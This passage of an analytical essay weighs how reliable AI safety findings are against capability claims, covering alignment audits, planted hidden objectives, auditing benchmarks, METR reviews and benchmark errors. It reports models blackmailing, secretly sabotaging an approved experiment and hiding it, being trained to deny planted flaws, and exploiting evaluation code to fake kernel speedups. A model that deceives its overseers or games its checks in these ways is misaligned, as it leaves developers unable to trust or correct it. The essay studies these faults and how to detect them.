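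Leike calls the audits very imperfect, so he looks for agreement among different kinds of evidence. Scores on fixed tests and users' impressions of the models also improved. Anthropic's researchers examined the models' internal workings to estimate how much the results were distorted by models recognizing the tests, and judged the effect minor compared with the progress. These measures have different weaknesses. A model that behaves well only when tested could pass both the audits and the fixed tests, but its users might notice the bad behavior. Users would probably miss a rare or well-hidden fault, but an examination of the model's internal workings might find it. Evidence of this kind would lower the remaining risk in the earlier example of ten studies with the same flaw.

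Simple changes in training also had large effects. Anthropic added new training examples and reinforcement-learning tasks to discourage "agentic misalignment", its name for harmful actions, such as blackmail, that a model takes while working on its own. The measured rate of these actions fell to about zero with Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there.

Leike doesn't claim that these methods would work on a superintelligence. He calls aligning present models, whose output people can still read and understand, "easy mode". But he thinks the immediate task is only to build a system that does alignment research as well as human researchers do, and that they can trust more than they trust themselves. They could follow its work because it would be in their own field. He argues that if people can work out how to align a superintelligence, such a system can too.

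Leike admits that his team has made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite focusing on them for much of 2025 in its research on supervising AI systems. The team doesn't know why, but its best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which it has reliable answers don't benefit from reasoning, so its techniques don't help. Leike hopes to get around the problem by working where progress is measurable, refining grading rules elsewhere, and having models repeat the most interesting results many times. Whether that would be enough for automated research is a separate dispute.

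### When training resembles the test

Anthropic's later experiments support and qualify this account. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, including Leike, 2026) used simulated dilemmas that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 gave in 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts in which a model resists very similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the transcripts also showed the model reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this data it fell to about 1%.

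But training on scenarios so close to the test did not reduce misbehaviour on broader audits kept separate from training. The low score was to that extent a false positive. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. They also trained the model to give thoughtful advice to users facing ethical dilemmas, a task quite unlike the test. This training matched the best result with about 1/28 of the data and did better on a broader audit.

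This weakens one of Leike's examples. Sonnet 4.5, the first model with a blackmail rate near zero, was one of only two released models that Anthropic had trained on scenarios resembling the test. In unfamiliar situations it still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The near-zero rates of the later models are better evidence. Sonnet 4.5's results also fit Leike's wider argument, since a different measure detected misbehavior that the narrow test had missed.

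The better training did not end misbehaviour. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, used simulations to look for new faults in models from several companies and found four kinds, including secret changes to code and help with fraud. In one scenario, an AI research assistant objects to an experiment that its human colleagues have approved. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and concealed this in 11 of them. Ten other models never interfered secretly in a combined 200 runs, though they often interfered openly. The researchers had adjusted the scenario to provoke such behaviour, particularly in Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.5, so these results do not estimate how often it happens in ordinary use.

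A near-zero blackmail rate did not guarantee good behaviour in general. But researchers found the new faults in simulations, where nobody got hurt, and could describe them precisely enough for developers to test for them.

### Planting a flaw on purpose

Leike's measures could agree and still all be wrong, because nobody has an independent list of a model's real faults. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) explains that researchers often don't know the ground truth about misalignment that arises naturally, and struggle to control for other influences. They can get round this by creating the ground truth themselves. One team trains a known flaw into a model and usually trains the model to deny it. Investigators who haven't been told the flaw then examine the model, and the team compares their conclusions with the flaw it planted.

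In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a reward-hacking objective and conceal it, then had four teams investigate the model without knowing what the objective was. Three teams found it. That is encouraging, but with only four teams, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 19% to 99%. People who have learned the answer also can't repeat the test, so in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the same task to an AI investigator, which they could run as often as they liked. It succeeded 13% of the time and tended to stick with its early guesses. Running many investigators at once and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%.

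A single planted flaw is weak evidence about flaws in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, inventing citations and a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it or on invented documents that describe it. They also used two methods of training the models not to confess, one of which worked better. There is one model for each combination of behaviour, planting method and method of training against confession.

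The investigator, a small Anthropic model called Claude Haiku 4.5, made 16 attempts on each target with each set of tools. In each attempt, it talked to the target, used any extra tool it had, and then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. The attempt succeeded if any guess matched.

| Flawed models | Investigator | Success |
|---|---|---|
| One model (Marks and colleagues) | Four human teams | 3 of 4 |
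| The same model (Bricken and colleagues) | One AI agent | 13% |
| The same model | Many AI agents with pooled findings | 42% |
| All AuditBench models (Sheshadri and colleagues) | AI agent with ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| All AuditBench models | AI agent with the best extra tool | 58.0% |
| Easiest group in AuditBench | AI agent, average over tools | 51.3% |
| Hardest group in AuditBench | AI agent, average over tools | 22.2% |

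The best tool had another AI model write many varied pieces of raw text, outside the usual chat format, for the target to continue. A model that keeps a secret as an assistant may reveal it in such text. With this tool, the investigator succeeded 86.6% of the time on the easiest group, models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession. On models trained on demonstrations and given the stronger training, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

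At these detection rates, a clean audit may be weak evidence that a model has no such flaw. Suppose an evaluator initially puts the chance of a flaw at 50%, and the investigator reports "no flaw" whenever it fails to find one and never raises a false alarm. If the investigator finds 86.6% of flaws, a clean report lowers that chance to 0.134/1.134, or 12%. If it finds 22.2%, the chance falls only to 0.778/1.778, or 44%.

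Repeating the same audit may not help much, because the investigator can fail for the same reason each time. The investigator found one model's bias against AI regulation in one of 16 attempts by chat alone, and in 14 with a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words. Sometimes the investigator had the evidence and misread it. For example, it saw summaries describing a model that grew increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, which was the planted behaviour, but concluded that the model was sycophantic.

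Haiku 4.5 was far from the strongest model available even when the benchmark came out, so today's investigators would probably do better. But the test is also easier than evaluating a model before release, because the investigator can assume that every model has a planted behaviour and gets ten guesses. A pre-release evaluator doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and has to reach a verdict. A more realistic test would mix flawed models with sound ones and ask for a single judgement on each.

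### How far planted flaws resemble natural ones

Success at finding planted flaws is a reason for confidence about natural ones only if investigators find both kinds about equally often. Planted flaws may well be easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and readable part of its internal workings, and a flaw that emerges more diffusely might leave no such trace. Results from AuditBench suggest that this difference matters. The same 14 behaviours were much easier to find in some groups of models than in others, depending on how the researchers had planted and concealed them. Nobody knows which of these groups future models will resemble most.

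Planted flaws may also be harder to examine than natural ones, because training in a flaw can damage the rest of the model and the damage can interfere with the tools. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) compared models that had learned the same planted behaviour by different methods. In one pair, both models showed a cake-baking quirk about 71% of the time, but one could no longer answer ordinary questions without repeating itself. Across 19 such models, a tool that reads a model's intermediate predictions worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). An undamaged model with a natural flaw might therefore be easier to examine with this tool than some of the models researchers practise on.

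The planted flaw may also be weaker than its makers think. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models under criteria fixed in advance. To pass, a model had to show its documented behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than Qwen3-14B, the ordinary model used for comparison. Only seven passed. An investigator who finds nothing in one of the other six may have missed very little. The AuditBench success rates above come from different models, built on the larger Llama 3.3 70B, which all showed their planted behaviour more strongly than the original Llama model did. The 2026 paper's method of exposing hidden behaviour worked on all seven models that passed, which had the plainest flaws.

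Auditors have also found flaws that nobody planted. Kutasov and colleagues report that Anthropic ran its first live alignment assessment while training its Claude 4 models, and that the assessment found agentic misalignment and several other problems. Nobody knows how many other flaws it missed, so such successes don't show what share of flaws an assessment catches.

### Results that would shift the argument

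Developers could estimate that denominator the way biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake, by sampling twice and counting the overlap. Two teams would audit the same new model without sharing their findings. If one team finds *a* flaws, the other finds *b*, and *m* appear on both lists, the total is roughly *ab/m*. For example, if the teams find 20 and 15 flaws, with 10 in common, the estimate is 30. Together they have found 25 different flaws, so about five remain.

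The estimate assumes that the teams' chances of finding a flaw are independent. If both teams miss the same kinds of flaw, their findings will overlap misleadingly often and the estimate will be too low. A later search using different methods would test for this. If it kept finding about as many new flaws as the first two teams had predicted, Griffin and Bowkis would have less reason to think that proxies hide systematic errors. If it found a serious flaw in a model that had passed audits, fixed tests, internal examination and months of mass use, Leike's measures would share a blind spot, and their agreement would be much weaker evidence.

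Results on planted flaws could also change minds on both sides. If investigators kept finding the flaws at high rates as models grew stronger, across many ways of planting and hiding them, it would be harder to dismiss that success as a product of artificial training. If success rates fell with each generation of models, even with equally strong investigators, that would count against Leike's plan to improve safeguards step by step along with the models.

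For conceptual work, the most useful experiment would adapt Carlsmith's planted mistakes to test Wentworth's worry. Researchers could take a sound safety analysis, remove a consideration the conclusion depends on, and ask AI-assisted reviewers whether anything is missing. If the reviewers rarely noticed the omission, Carlsmith would have to give up much of his hope for conceptual research. Wentworth could still object to a result where they nearly always noticed, because researchers can remove only the considerations they already know about.

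## The case that other research errors cost as much

Even if wrong safety findings last longer than wrong capability claims, they may do no more harm than other mistakes in AI research. A developer can reject a fix that works, conclude that a model is incapable of something dangerous when it isn't, or spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a model that disappoints. Economists who study drug approval have argued that regulators often give too little weight to the harm of rejecting a good drug. Extending their argument to alignment fixes is a reconstruction, as are the objections based on missed capabilities and failed training runs, though there are documented cases of both.

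### When to accept a fix

A developer who rejects a working fix may release the model without it, exposing users to bad behaviour the fix would have prevented. The developer may instead delay a useful model while looking for another fix. Researchers may also abandon a good line of work, and nobody finds out that the fix works because nobody uses it.

Let p be the probability that a fix works, C_FP the cost of wrongly accepting it and C_FN the cost of wrongly rejecting it. Accepting the fix is a mistake only if it fails, so the expected cost of accepting is (1 − p) × C_FP. Rejecting it is a mistake only if it works, so the expected cost of rejecting is p × C_FN. The developer should accept when

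(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN, which means p > C_FP/(C_FP + C_FN)

Under the principle of inductive risk, if the two errors are equally harmful, the developer should accept any fix that is more likely than not to work. If a false positive does 99 times as much harm as a false negative, the fix's probability of working has to exceed 99%.

A single positive result rarely gives that much confidence. In the earlier example, where 100 of 1,000 ideas work, an idea that passes one test has a 64% chance of working. That is enough to accept the idea if false positives and false negatives are equally harmful, but if a false positive is twice as harmful, the threshold rises to 67%. A second independent pass raises the chance to about 97%, and a third to 99.8%. But each extra test also rejects a fifth of the remaining good ideas.

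| Tests an idea must pass | Good ideas rejected, of 100 | Bad ideas accepted, of 900 | Total cost if both errors cost 1 | Total cost if a false positive costs 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 20 | 45 | 65 | 4,475 |
| Two | 36 | 2.3 | 38 | 259 |
| Three | 49 | 0.1 | 49 | 60 |

Leaving aside the resources that testing takes, a second test is worthwhile even when the two kinds of error are equally bad, because it removes about 43 bad ideas and loses 16 good ones. A third is worthwhile only if a false positive is at least six times as bad as a false negative. If it is 99 times as bad, the strict standard is clearly right, but it throws away almost half of the fixes that work.

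### The comparison with drug approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces the same trade-off. A drug that does nothing has a 2.5% chance of passing a typical trial. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) used data on the US burden of different diseases to set the cost of each error, then looked for the approval standard with the lowest expected cost.

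For pancreatic cancer, assumed to be a terminal illness with no existing therapy, the best standard would let 27.9% of useless drugs pass, but patients would lose fewer of the good ones. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the usual 2.5% was too lax, and the best figure was 1.2%, according to FEE, a free-market advocacy group.

Lo told Outsourcing-Pharma, in *Clinical trial study design* (2017), that matching the standard to the disease would lead to more approvals and encourage companies to develop more innovative treatments. FEE thinks the analysis still understates the harm done by caution, because it assumes a fixed supply of drugs to test. Larger trials are more expensive, so a cautious regulator also leads companies to develop fewer drugs. Similarly, if every alignment fix needs months of testing before a developer will try it, researchers may propose fewer fixes, and small teams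 may give up.

The significance level is one of several choices that determine the balance. In the journal version of the analysis, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) list others, including which patients to enrol, what outcome to measure and how long to follow the patients. Alignment researchers make similar choices when they decide which prompts to use and how to grade the answers.

The comparison suggests treating some alignment fixes more leniently than others. A fix for a serious fault in a model that people already use, with no alternative available, resembles a drug for pancreatic cancer. But alignment researchers would struggle to repeat the calculation. They have no equivalent of the burden-of-disease data, and the method also requires an estimate, made before the trial begins, of how likely a treatment is to work. *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA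 draft guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA's draft guidance on such methods describes this estimate as pre-study information. Medical researchers can base it on a long record of past trials, but alignment researchers have measured the eventual success of few fixes. The risk also falls on different people. A dying patient can choose to take an unproven drug, but a badly aligned model may harm people who never agreed to use it.

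### Models wrongly judged incapable

Developers often argue that a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to cause a disaster. If they are wrong, they may release or use a dangerous model, just as they might if they wrongly concluded that it was honest. This mistake involves missing a capability, but it is still a false positive in the sense used here, because being unable to cause a disaster is a good property.

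METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has twice examined such arguments from Anthropic. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development, because the model could not easily do the work of Anthropic's entry-level researchers. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. In May 2026, METR criticised that survey in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

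The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Five of the 16 participants first gave an answer other than "unlikely", the lowest option, which was defined as a chance below 50%. When Anthropic asked them to clarify, four put the chance below 50% and one never answered directly. Anthropic still wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR objected that this counted a missing answer as a no. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic put strong pressure on the five, but it warned that following up only on the worrying answers can make a model look less capable.

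Even 16 carefully considered answers of "below 50%" are compatible with a large risk. Under the acceptance rule, a developer who thinks wrongly trusting a model is 99 times as bad as wrongly holding it back must be 99% sure that the model is incapable. The survey had no option for expressing that much confidence, and METR recommended adding one, such as "less than 1%".

METR also thought Anthropic had set out to rule out too little. AI systems could do all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction of research. That would fall short of full automation but could still speed up AI progress enormously.

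METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but mostly for reasons not in Anthropic's report. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. Anthropic's conclusion was therefore probably correct, but some of the best evidence for it came only after the model's release.

The next case was closer. Anthropic's August 2026 report covered its models as of July 15, including Model 2, which was more capable than anything it had released. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that the company did not plan to release it. The question was now whether AI had doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic from the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to the research. In the published report, Anthropic wrote that AI had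 sped up its work considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2".

Brinsa (2026) describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* how Anthropic was less certain in a private version it shared with METR. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

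Anthropic calls a doubling a "potential early warning", in a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Crossing the threshold would not mean that a catastrophe was close. But by the time its models crossed it, Anthropic planned to have extra safeguards in place, including ambitious security projects and central logs of all critical AI development, which AI systems would search for problems. If the company noticed the doubling late, those safeguards could be late too. METR's review appeared 16 weeks after July 15.

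More measurement has not settled the matter. Most of the METR staff who studied Anthropic's progress concluded that in October 2026 its models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa reports that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Their main analysis of benchmark scores gave 1.9, but the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how difficult they assumed the tasks were. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) takes the same evidence to show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

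Outsiders can do little to resolve the disagreement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The evaluators had seen that evidence, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's internal report with only the report itself to work from. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure, so a benchmark will not necessarily soon expose a wrong claim that a model lacks one of them.

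### Failed training runs

Wrong decisions in capabilities research can be very expensive even when nobody is in danger. By December 2024, OpenAI had carried out at least two large training runs for Orion, its planned successor to GPT-4, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report excerpted by Slashdot. Each run took months and cost around half a billion dollars in computing, and each time new problems appeared and the model fell short of researchers' hopes. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had expected Orion around mid-2024. The two runs together cost about $1 billion, not counting the delay. Meta had a comparable disappointment with its Llama 4 Behemoth model, which SemiAnalysis called an "epic fail" in *Meta Superintelligence Leadership Compute, Talent, and Data*.

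Developers try to avoid such losses by testing ideas on a smaller scale first. According to Fanatical Futurist (2025), OpenAI began a run called Arrakis in mid-2023 that also tested a new design for Orion. It went slowly, which suggested that a full-sized run would take a very long time and cost a great deal. Victor and Holmes reported in *OpenAI Dropped Work on New 'Arrakis' AI Model in Rare Setback* that OpenAI eventually gave up on Arrakis, which it had hoped would make its chatbot cheaper to run.

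The $1 billion is not quite the price of a false positive. OpenAI went ahead with Orion after a warning, and the *Journal* suggested that the world might not contain enough data to make the model as smart as OpenAI wanted, which is a different problem from an experiment giving the wrong answer. OpenAI's researchers presumably learned something from the runs, so not all of the money was wasted. Still, if a false result from a small experiment led a developer to start a run of this size, the loss could easily reach half a billion dollars.

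### How far the objections succeed

Rejecting good alignment fixes does harm, which is a reason not to demand near-certainty for every fix. But it doesn't refute the claim that false positives do more harm in alignment research than in capabilities research. That claim compares only false positives across the two fields, and a wrongly rejected fix is a false negative.

How sure a developer needs to be that a fix works depends on what it will do with the fix. Suppose it will release the model either way. If using a worthless fix does 1 unit of harm through wasted computing and side effects, and leaving out a working one does 10, the developer should use any fix with more than a 1/(1 + 10), or 9%, chance of working. Now suppose it will release the model only if it trusts the fix. If releasing the model with a failed fix does 99 units of harm and an unnecessary delay does 1, the developer needs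 to be 99% sure. Evidence that justifies including a fix in training can therefore be far too weak to justify a release.

Missed dangerous capabilities refute the claim only if measuring what models can do belongs to capabilities research. Some errors in that field would then be as dangerous as errors about alignment. But developers use a finding that a model lacks a dangerous capability in the same way as a finding that it is honest, as a reason to believe the model is safe. Both findings usually rest on a search that found nothing. It makes more sense to group them together and compare them with findings that a model is good at something, such as writing code. Under that grouping, missed dangerous capabilities don't refute the claim.

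People may still correct mistaken safety findings about a model's abilities faster than mistaken findings about its aims. Once a model is public, millions of users try to get as much out of it as they can, and one of them may discover an ability that the developer missed. A model with hidden aims has no reason to make them so easy to find. Findings about abilities mostly lose this advantage when a developer keeps a model for internal use, as Anthropic does with Model 2.

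Failed training runs show that a false positive about safety does not always do more damage than one about capability. Wasting half a billion dollars is worse than releasing a slightly sycophantic chatbot and correcting it a week later. But the loss from a failed run is limited, falls mainly on the company and its investors, and becomes obvious when the model performs badly. The loss from a wrong safety finding may have no such limit. A one-in-a-thousand chance of $500 billion in damage has the same expected cost as one of the Orion runs. If the chance were one in a million, the damage would have to reach $500 trillion, several times the world's annual economic output.

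## How quickly wrong capability claims are corrected

Outsiders and developers have taken from two days to about a year and a half to correct well-known errors about AI capabilities. They were quickest to correct spectacular claims about code or models that anyone could run. Claims of a modest improvement over an older method usually lasted longer, as did the belief that a popular coding test still measured coding ability.

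### Spectacular claims that anyone could check

In February 2025 the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which uses language models to write kernels, the small programs that do a model's arithmetic on graphics chips. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, quotes the company's claim that its kernels ran up to 10 to 100 times as fast as those of PyTorch, a standard software library. Users could run and time the kernels, and within the week they found that the system made training slower than usual. One measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model*, a reposted TechCrunch report.

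In a statement reproduced in *AI CUDA Engineer*, Sakana explained that its system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code, which let it avoid the check for correct answers in a number of cases. The updated version of *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* reports that the company apologised, tightened the evaluation and began revising its paper.

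This was reward hacking, which is common when models write kernels. *KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, gives examples of programs that do nothing and still pass because of how the test reuses memory. Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) describes a kernel the company caught in January 2026, which appeared to run 104 times as fast as PyTorch but was reading garbage. It passed every check until the team added a determinism check, which tests whether the same input always gives the same output.

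Another correction in January 2026 involved the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1. IQuestLab had reported that the model solved 81.4% of SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 real programming problems. According to AiCybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1*, the lab had used outdated test software, which let the model look at later changes to the code it was supposed to repair. IQuestLab reran the test in the official environment and published a score of 76.2%, or 26 fewer problems solved.

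An older case shows that people can stop believing a claim well before they know the truth. On 5 September 2024 Matt Shumer, head of the startup HyperWrite, called his company's Reflection 70B, a modified version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, "the world's top open-source model". Two days later the independent tester Artificial Analysis reported that it did no better than the older Llama 3 70B on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and significantly worse than Llama 3.1 70B, according to OODA Loop's *New open source AI leader Reflection 70B's performance questioned, accused of 'fraud'*. Shumer apologised five days after the announcement, according to Davison in *IBM experts break down LLM benchmarks and best practices*.

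Working out the real scores took longer. VentureBeat (2024) reported that nearly a month after the launch, Sahil Chaudhary, whose company had supplied the training data, found a bug in the evaluation code. He lowered the score on MATH, a mathematics test, from 79.7% to 70.8%. But his new MMLU score was slightly higher than the original, and one sceptic pointed out that he could have trained a different model by then. In the meantime, anyone choosing a model only needed to know that the original claim was unreliable.

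### Speedups over a badly tuned rival

An optimiser is the rule that training uses to adjust a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Most developers of large language models have used one called AdamW, and many papers have proposed replacements that supposedly train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten of these with AdamW on models of 0.1 billion to 1.2 billion parameters.

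Every optimiser has settings, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment. Wen and colleagues tuned each optimiser separately, changing one setting at a time until no change helped much. For the largest models, where a full search would have cost too much, they predicted good settings from the smaller ones. They then estimated how much training data AdamW would need to match each rival's result:

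speedup = data AdamW needs / data the rival needs

No rival optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and the advantage shrank to about 1.1 times for the largest models. Much of the gain originally reported had come from weak baselines. Several of the earlier papers had used a recipe in which changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model. A new optimiser could therefore appear to double training speed without being any better than a well-tuned AdamW. Soap, whose designers had tuned AdamW separately, came closest to matching its claimed speedup, which was 1.4 times.

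Tuning the baseline doesn't always make a comparison fair. The Sophia paper reported that its optimizer was twice as fast as AdamW with a tuned learning rate. But the software used in the tests did not fully shuffle the training data, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than it would otherwise have been. With properly shuffled data, Wen and colleagues found no significant advantage for Sophia on models below 0.5 billion parameters.

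Their correction may have gone too far. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a different rule to adjust the settings as models grew. Three of the new optimisers, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo, then stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. The advantage quickly vanished when the settings were scaled badly. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (September 2026) reported gains of 1.4 to 1.7 times for Muon and 1.3 to 1.7 times for SOAP across most lengths of training.

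These disagreements are hard to settle because small differences in a model's error correspond to large differences in computing. Qiu and colleagues use the relation

change in computing ≈ change in error / α

where both changes are percentages and α can be as low as 0.05. A 2% difference in error then translates into a 40% difference in estimated computing. A slightly bad setting can create or erase the whole advantage of a new optimiser.

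### Small gains on small tests

Chance can also make a training method look better than it is. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, and several teams then used reinforcement learning to improve the smaller models derived from it. Many reported their gains on AIME 2024, a 30-question mathematics exam on which one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points.

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) repeated the exam with different random seeds, which determine the random choices a model makes while answering. Scores on such small exams often varied by several points from run to run. Moving the same model to different hardware changed its score by up to 8 points. The researchers then tested all the models with the same software and hardware, and ran each model ten times on the small exams.

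The developers of Open-RS, one family of these models, had reported gains of 10 to 15% on several tests. In the repeated runs, Open-RS1 averaged 28.9% on AIME 2024, while the model it started from averaged 28.7%. The standard deviations between runs were 6.0 and 4.8 points, so the difference between one run of each model has a standard deviation of

√(6.0² + 4.8²) ≈ 7.7 points

If the variation follows a bell curve, about one such comparison in ten would show a gain of at least 10 points by luck. Averaging ten runs of each model cuts the standard deviation of the difference to 2.4 points.

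Some gains held up. DeepScaleR scored 37.0% on the 2024 exam, and on the 2025 exam it scored 30.3% against 22.3% for the model it was built from. Reinforcement learning also clearly improved models that had not already learned from R1's reasoning. Hochlehnert and colleagues corrected the errors about the smaller models derived from R1 in April 2025, within about three months. That was quick for claims about small, relative gains, partly because the models were public and took little enough compute to run many times.

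### A coding test that lost its value

Benchmarks expose false claims only while they work. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after experts had reviewed 1,699 problems and kept 500. In each problem, a model receives a description of a software bug and has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. The benchmark became a standard part of model announcements, but Willison (2026) notes in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* that the labs usually reported their own scores.

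In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two faults that distorted the results in opposite directions. Some hidden tests rejected correct solutions, for example by requiring a function name that the problem description did not mention. Among 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently, engineers found serious flaws in 82 (59.4%). If the other 418 problems in the benchmark were all sound, a model that solved only those would score 83.6%, and the leading model had already reached 80.9%.

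The other fault was contamination: models had seen some of the problems or answers during training. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. It then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, and each could recall details of some problems or their solutions. Unlike the flawed tests, which produce false negatives, contamination produces false positives because it raises a model's score without any gain in ability.

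The error lasted at most 18 months, since OpenAI thinks the benchmark worked well at first. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but it had similar problems. The best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which OpenAI published later in 2026, estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a score of 80.3% means the model passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests so lax that an incomplete fix can pass.

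A programmer who pays for a coding model can see whether it repairs their code, regardless of its benchmark score. But OpenAI also uses such scores in its Preparedness Framework, its rules for managing severe risks, to inform deployment decisions. A programmer's experience is a much weaker check on those decisions, so an error in measuring capability can become an error in a safety case, like the mistaken judgements of incapability discussed earlier.

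### When users misjudge the benefit

Customers can correct a wrong claim about a product only if they can tell when the product falls short. In METR's 2025 trial, which Willison summarises, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers believed that AI was making them faster, but they took 19% longer with it (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

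METR started a larger experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the ten developers from the original trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new participants took an estimated 4% less time, and that interval also included a slowdown. METR considers all these figures unreliable. Many developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. For the same reason, between 30% and 50% of the developers surveyed held back some tasks, probably including many where AI would have helped most.

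METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but regards its data as very weak evidence of how much. Bowley (2026) reports in *METR's developer productivity research* that some people still presented the follow-up as proof of an 18% boost. From February to April, METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers about how much more value they created with AI, rather than how much faster they worked. Surveys can cover more kinds of work, but they rely on self-assessment, which misled developers in the first trial.

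The belief that AI sped up the developers in METR's study in early 2025 was a false positive, and METR corrected it within months. It is much harder to know how long that correction remained true, because the tools kept improving and fewer people were willing to work without them.

### Correcting a claim and correcting a decision

People can avoid acting on a wrong claim even when nobody retracts the paper it came from. Many papers had recommended new optimisers, but Wen and colleagues note that few developers of large models had adopted one. The main exception was the Kimi K2 model, which used a variant of Muon. Most large training runs therefore did not depend on the inflated estimates, which stayed in the literature.

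A more recent example is TurboQuant, Google's method for compressing the KV cache, the memory in which a model stores intermediate results for the text it has already processed. Genovese's *TurboQuant benchmark* gives Google's headline figures as at least six times less memory and up to eight times the speed. The TurboQuant paper also reported "absolute quality neutrality" at 3.5 bits per stored value, according to TechInformed. On one set of tests, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 50.06 both with and without this compression.

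vLLM's *A First Comprehensive Study of TurboQuant* put the method through harder tests in May 2026. vLLM is open-source software for running language models, so its developers had a practical reason to know whether the method worked. They used four models of 30 billion to more than 200 billion parameters, and compared TurboQuant with FP8, an established 8-bit format. FP8 doubled the capacity of the cache compared with the usual 16-bit format and allowed more work per second. Every version of TurboQuant saved more memory but slowed the work down. The most compressed versions lost up to 20 points on reasoning tasks, according to daily.dev's summary, though a 4-bit version remained useful where memory was scarce.

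TurboQuant's designers also face a complaint about a weak baseline. *Revisiting RaBitQ and TurboQuant*, a technical note from April 2026, argues that they tested a rival method, RaBitQ, under highly unfavourable conditions. According to BestHub's *TurboQuant's Alleged Misconduct*, the designers consider running time irrelevant to their main claim, which concerns how little information the compression loses. Zandieh, Daliri and colleagues presented that claim in *TurboQuant* at a leading machine-learning conference in 2026.

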